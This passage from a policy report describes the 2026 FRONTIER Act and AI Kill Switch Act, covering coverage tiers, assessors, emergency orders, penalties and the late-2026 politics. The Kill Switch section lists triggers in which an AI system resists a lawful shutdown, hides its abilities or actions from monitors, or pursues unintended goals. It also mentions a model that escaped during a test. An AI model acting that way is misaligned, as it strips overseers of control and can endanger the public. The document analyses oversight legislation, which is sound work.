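|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
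| Large | Over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Under Secretary |
| Very large | Over the past three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its safety measures are good enough |

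Obernolte and Trahan would count spending as well as revenue, so their proposal would cover a company that had spent billions on a model but had barely started to sell it. The June draft would not have covered such a company if its revenue was under $500 million.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition would exclude discrimination by hiring software and mistakes in facial recognition, two of the harms that most concerned Lieu in 2023.

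The organisations that assess the largest developers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would have no evidence comparable to the FDA's clinical trials, so two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

Each company would also choose and hire its own assessor, which could tempt it to look for a lenient one. Obernolte and Trahan tried to prevent this by requiring assessors to be independent of the AI industry. An assessor would usually lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

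The Secretary could then stop a company from developing or releasing the model, or using it internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew the final order only after finding again that the danger was imminent. Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million for most other violations, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

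The Under Secretary is the closest thing in these bills to a dedicated AI agency. The official's main job would be to make rules for AI, and the register resembles the one Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2023 as the start of an agency, though it would list developers instead of models. But the Under Secretary would work inside an existing department, deal only with catastrophic risk, and rely on others to go to court.

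The office might also have been weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Obernolte and Trahan created it in one line of the bill's definitions. The June draft had authorised money for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, but the bill did neither for the new office. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules, starting without staff. The result, according to the post, would be "an unprepared, underpowered office". This criticism is convincing, though Congress could fix most of these problems by amending the bill.

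A less obvious weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the law. Congress would have to amend the law, the slow process that Lieu had wanted an agency to avoid.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced his own bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which he wrote with Nathaniel Moran, would require the companies behind the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, order a shutdown.

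The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover a company if the computing power used to develop its system is worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering the system to others. The department would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

A company would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the system from answering requests, and shut it down completely. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or restoring an earlier version. Lieu had complained that officials had no such intermediate options when they restricted Anthropic's models in June.

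The department could issue an order only after a "covered incident", and only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill counts four kinds of event, as long as they happen outside structured testing:

- the system resists a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
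- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from the people monitoring it
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is very broad and, read literally, could include a customer service chatbot that keeps people talking when the company wanted short conversations. The department's order would have to be proportionate, so it could hardly shut down a model for that. But the company might still have to report the behavior within 15 days.

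A company could ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. It could also appeal to a federal court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and more direct than the Commission bill. In 2023 Lieu wanted 20 people to study every kind of AI and recommend rules, which would have needed another act of Congress to become law. In 2026 he proposed to regulate a few companies and one kind of danger, with the first rules due 90 days after enactment. At the same point after its own bill's enactment, the Commission would have been only a month past its first meeting. The 2026 bill would also let the department subpoena companies, a power the 2023 bill did not give the Commission. It resembles Lieu's nuclear launch bill in its directness.

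Rep. Ted Lieu's office promoted the AI Kill Switch Act as addressing the problems caused by the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that incident. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and that limit is harder to get around. The FRONTIER Act would cover this kind of case better, since its emergency orders could also apply to models that a company is still developing or uses only internally.

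The bill would also do little about models that people have already downloaded.

The two bills would be difficult to combine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by order of the Secretary of Commerce. Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model that was resisting its operators, and such a model would often pose that kind of risk. If Congress wanted both laws, it would have to decide which department was in charge in those cases.

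| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Highest ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per day |
| Highest penalty for defying an emergency order | | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |
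| Position in late November 2026 | Split into separate bills | In the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a rewrite under way | In the Homeland Security Committee |

None of these three proposals would create a dedicated AI agency. Other members also relied on existing regulators. For example, the Federal Trade Commission would enforce a bill on children's data that the American Action Forum, a think tank, includes in its table of AI bills. A less prominent bill may have proposed a new agency, but the main sponsors of AI legislation in the House had settled on existing departments.

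### The position in December 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. Jeffries was set to become Speaker in January 2027. On 18 November, House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership.

Lieu will therefore have much more influence than he had in 2023, when a Republican chair could leave his bill in committee without explanation. But Democrats still won't be able to pass AI laws alone. They will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short in both chambers of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump.

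Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in its last weeks. On 9 November he called the bill a "common sense idea" and said it could pass in that time, Broadband Breakfast reported. The AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the American Leadership in AI Act will each expire if not passed by 3 January 2027.

The main disagreement over the new rules was about preemption, which the Commission bill did not cover. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. Lieu said he would reject a law that prevented states from going further than the federal rules. He was drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a minimum standard and let states add to it.

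Trahan moved towards the same position after the election. On 19 November she published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Without Obernolte, the bill would be easier for Democrats to support, but a Republican president would be less likely to sign it.

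Democrats also disagreed about who in Congress should write AI laws. One option was a select panel, a temporary House committee that would deal only with AI. Jeffries declined to rule one out in October. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

A practical argument for a select panel is that it could consider the whole of a bill like the American Leadership in AI Act, which the House had sent to seven committees. But the existing committees know their own fields, and their leaders could obstruct a bill written without them. This resembles the dispute over whether to create a dedicated AI agency or keep the sectoral approach, but concerns Congress's own committees.

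A select panel would be more like the House Task Force than the Commission, because its members would be politicians. The House could create one without approval from the Senate or the president. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that plans to help write AI bills and quickly investigate AI malfunctions. Its leaders include Moran, who had worked with Lieu on the kill switch bill, and Don Beyer, who had worked with Lieu on the nuclear launch bill.

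In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint House-Senate committee on AI. He ran against Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he wanted such a committee.
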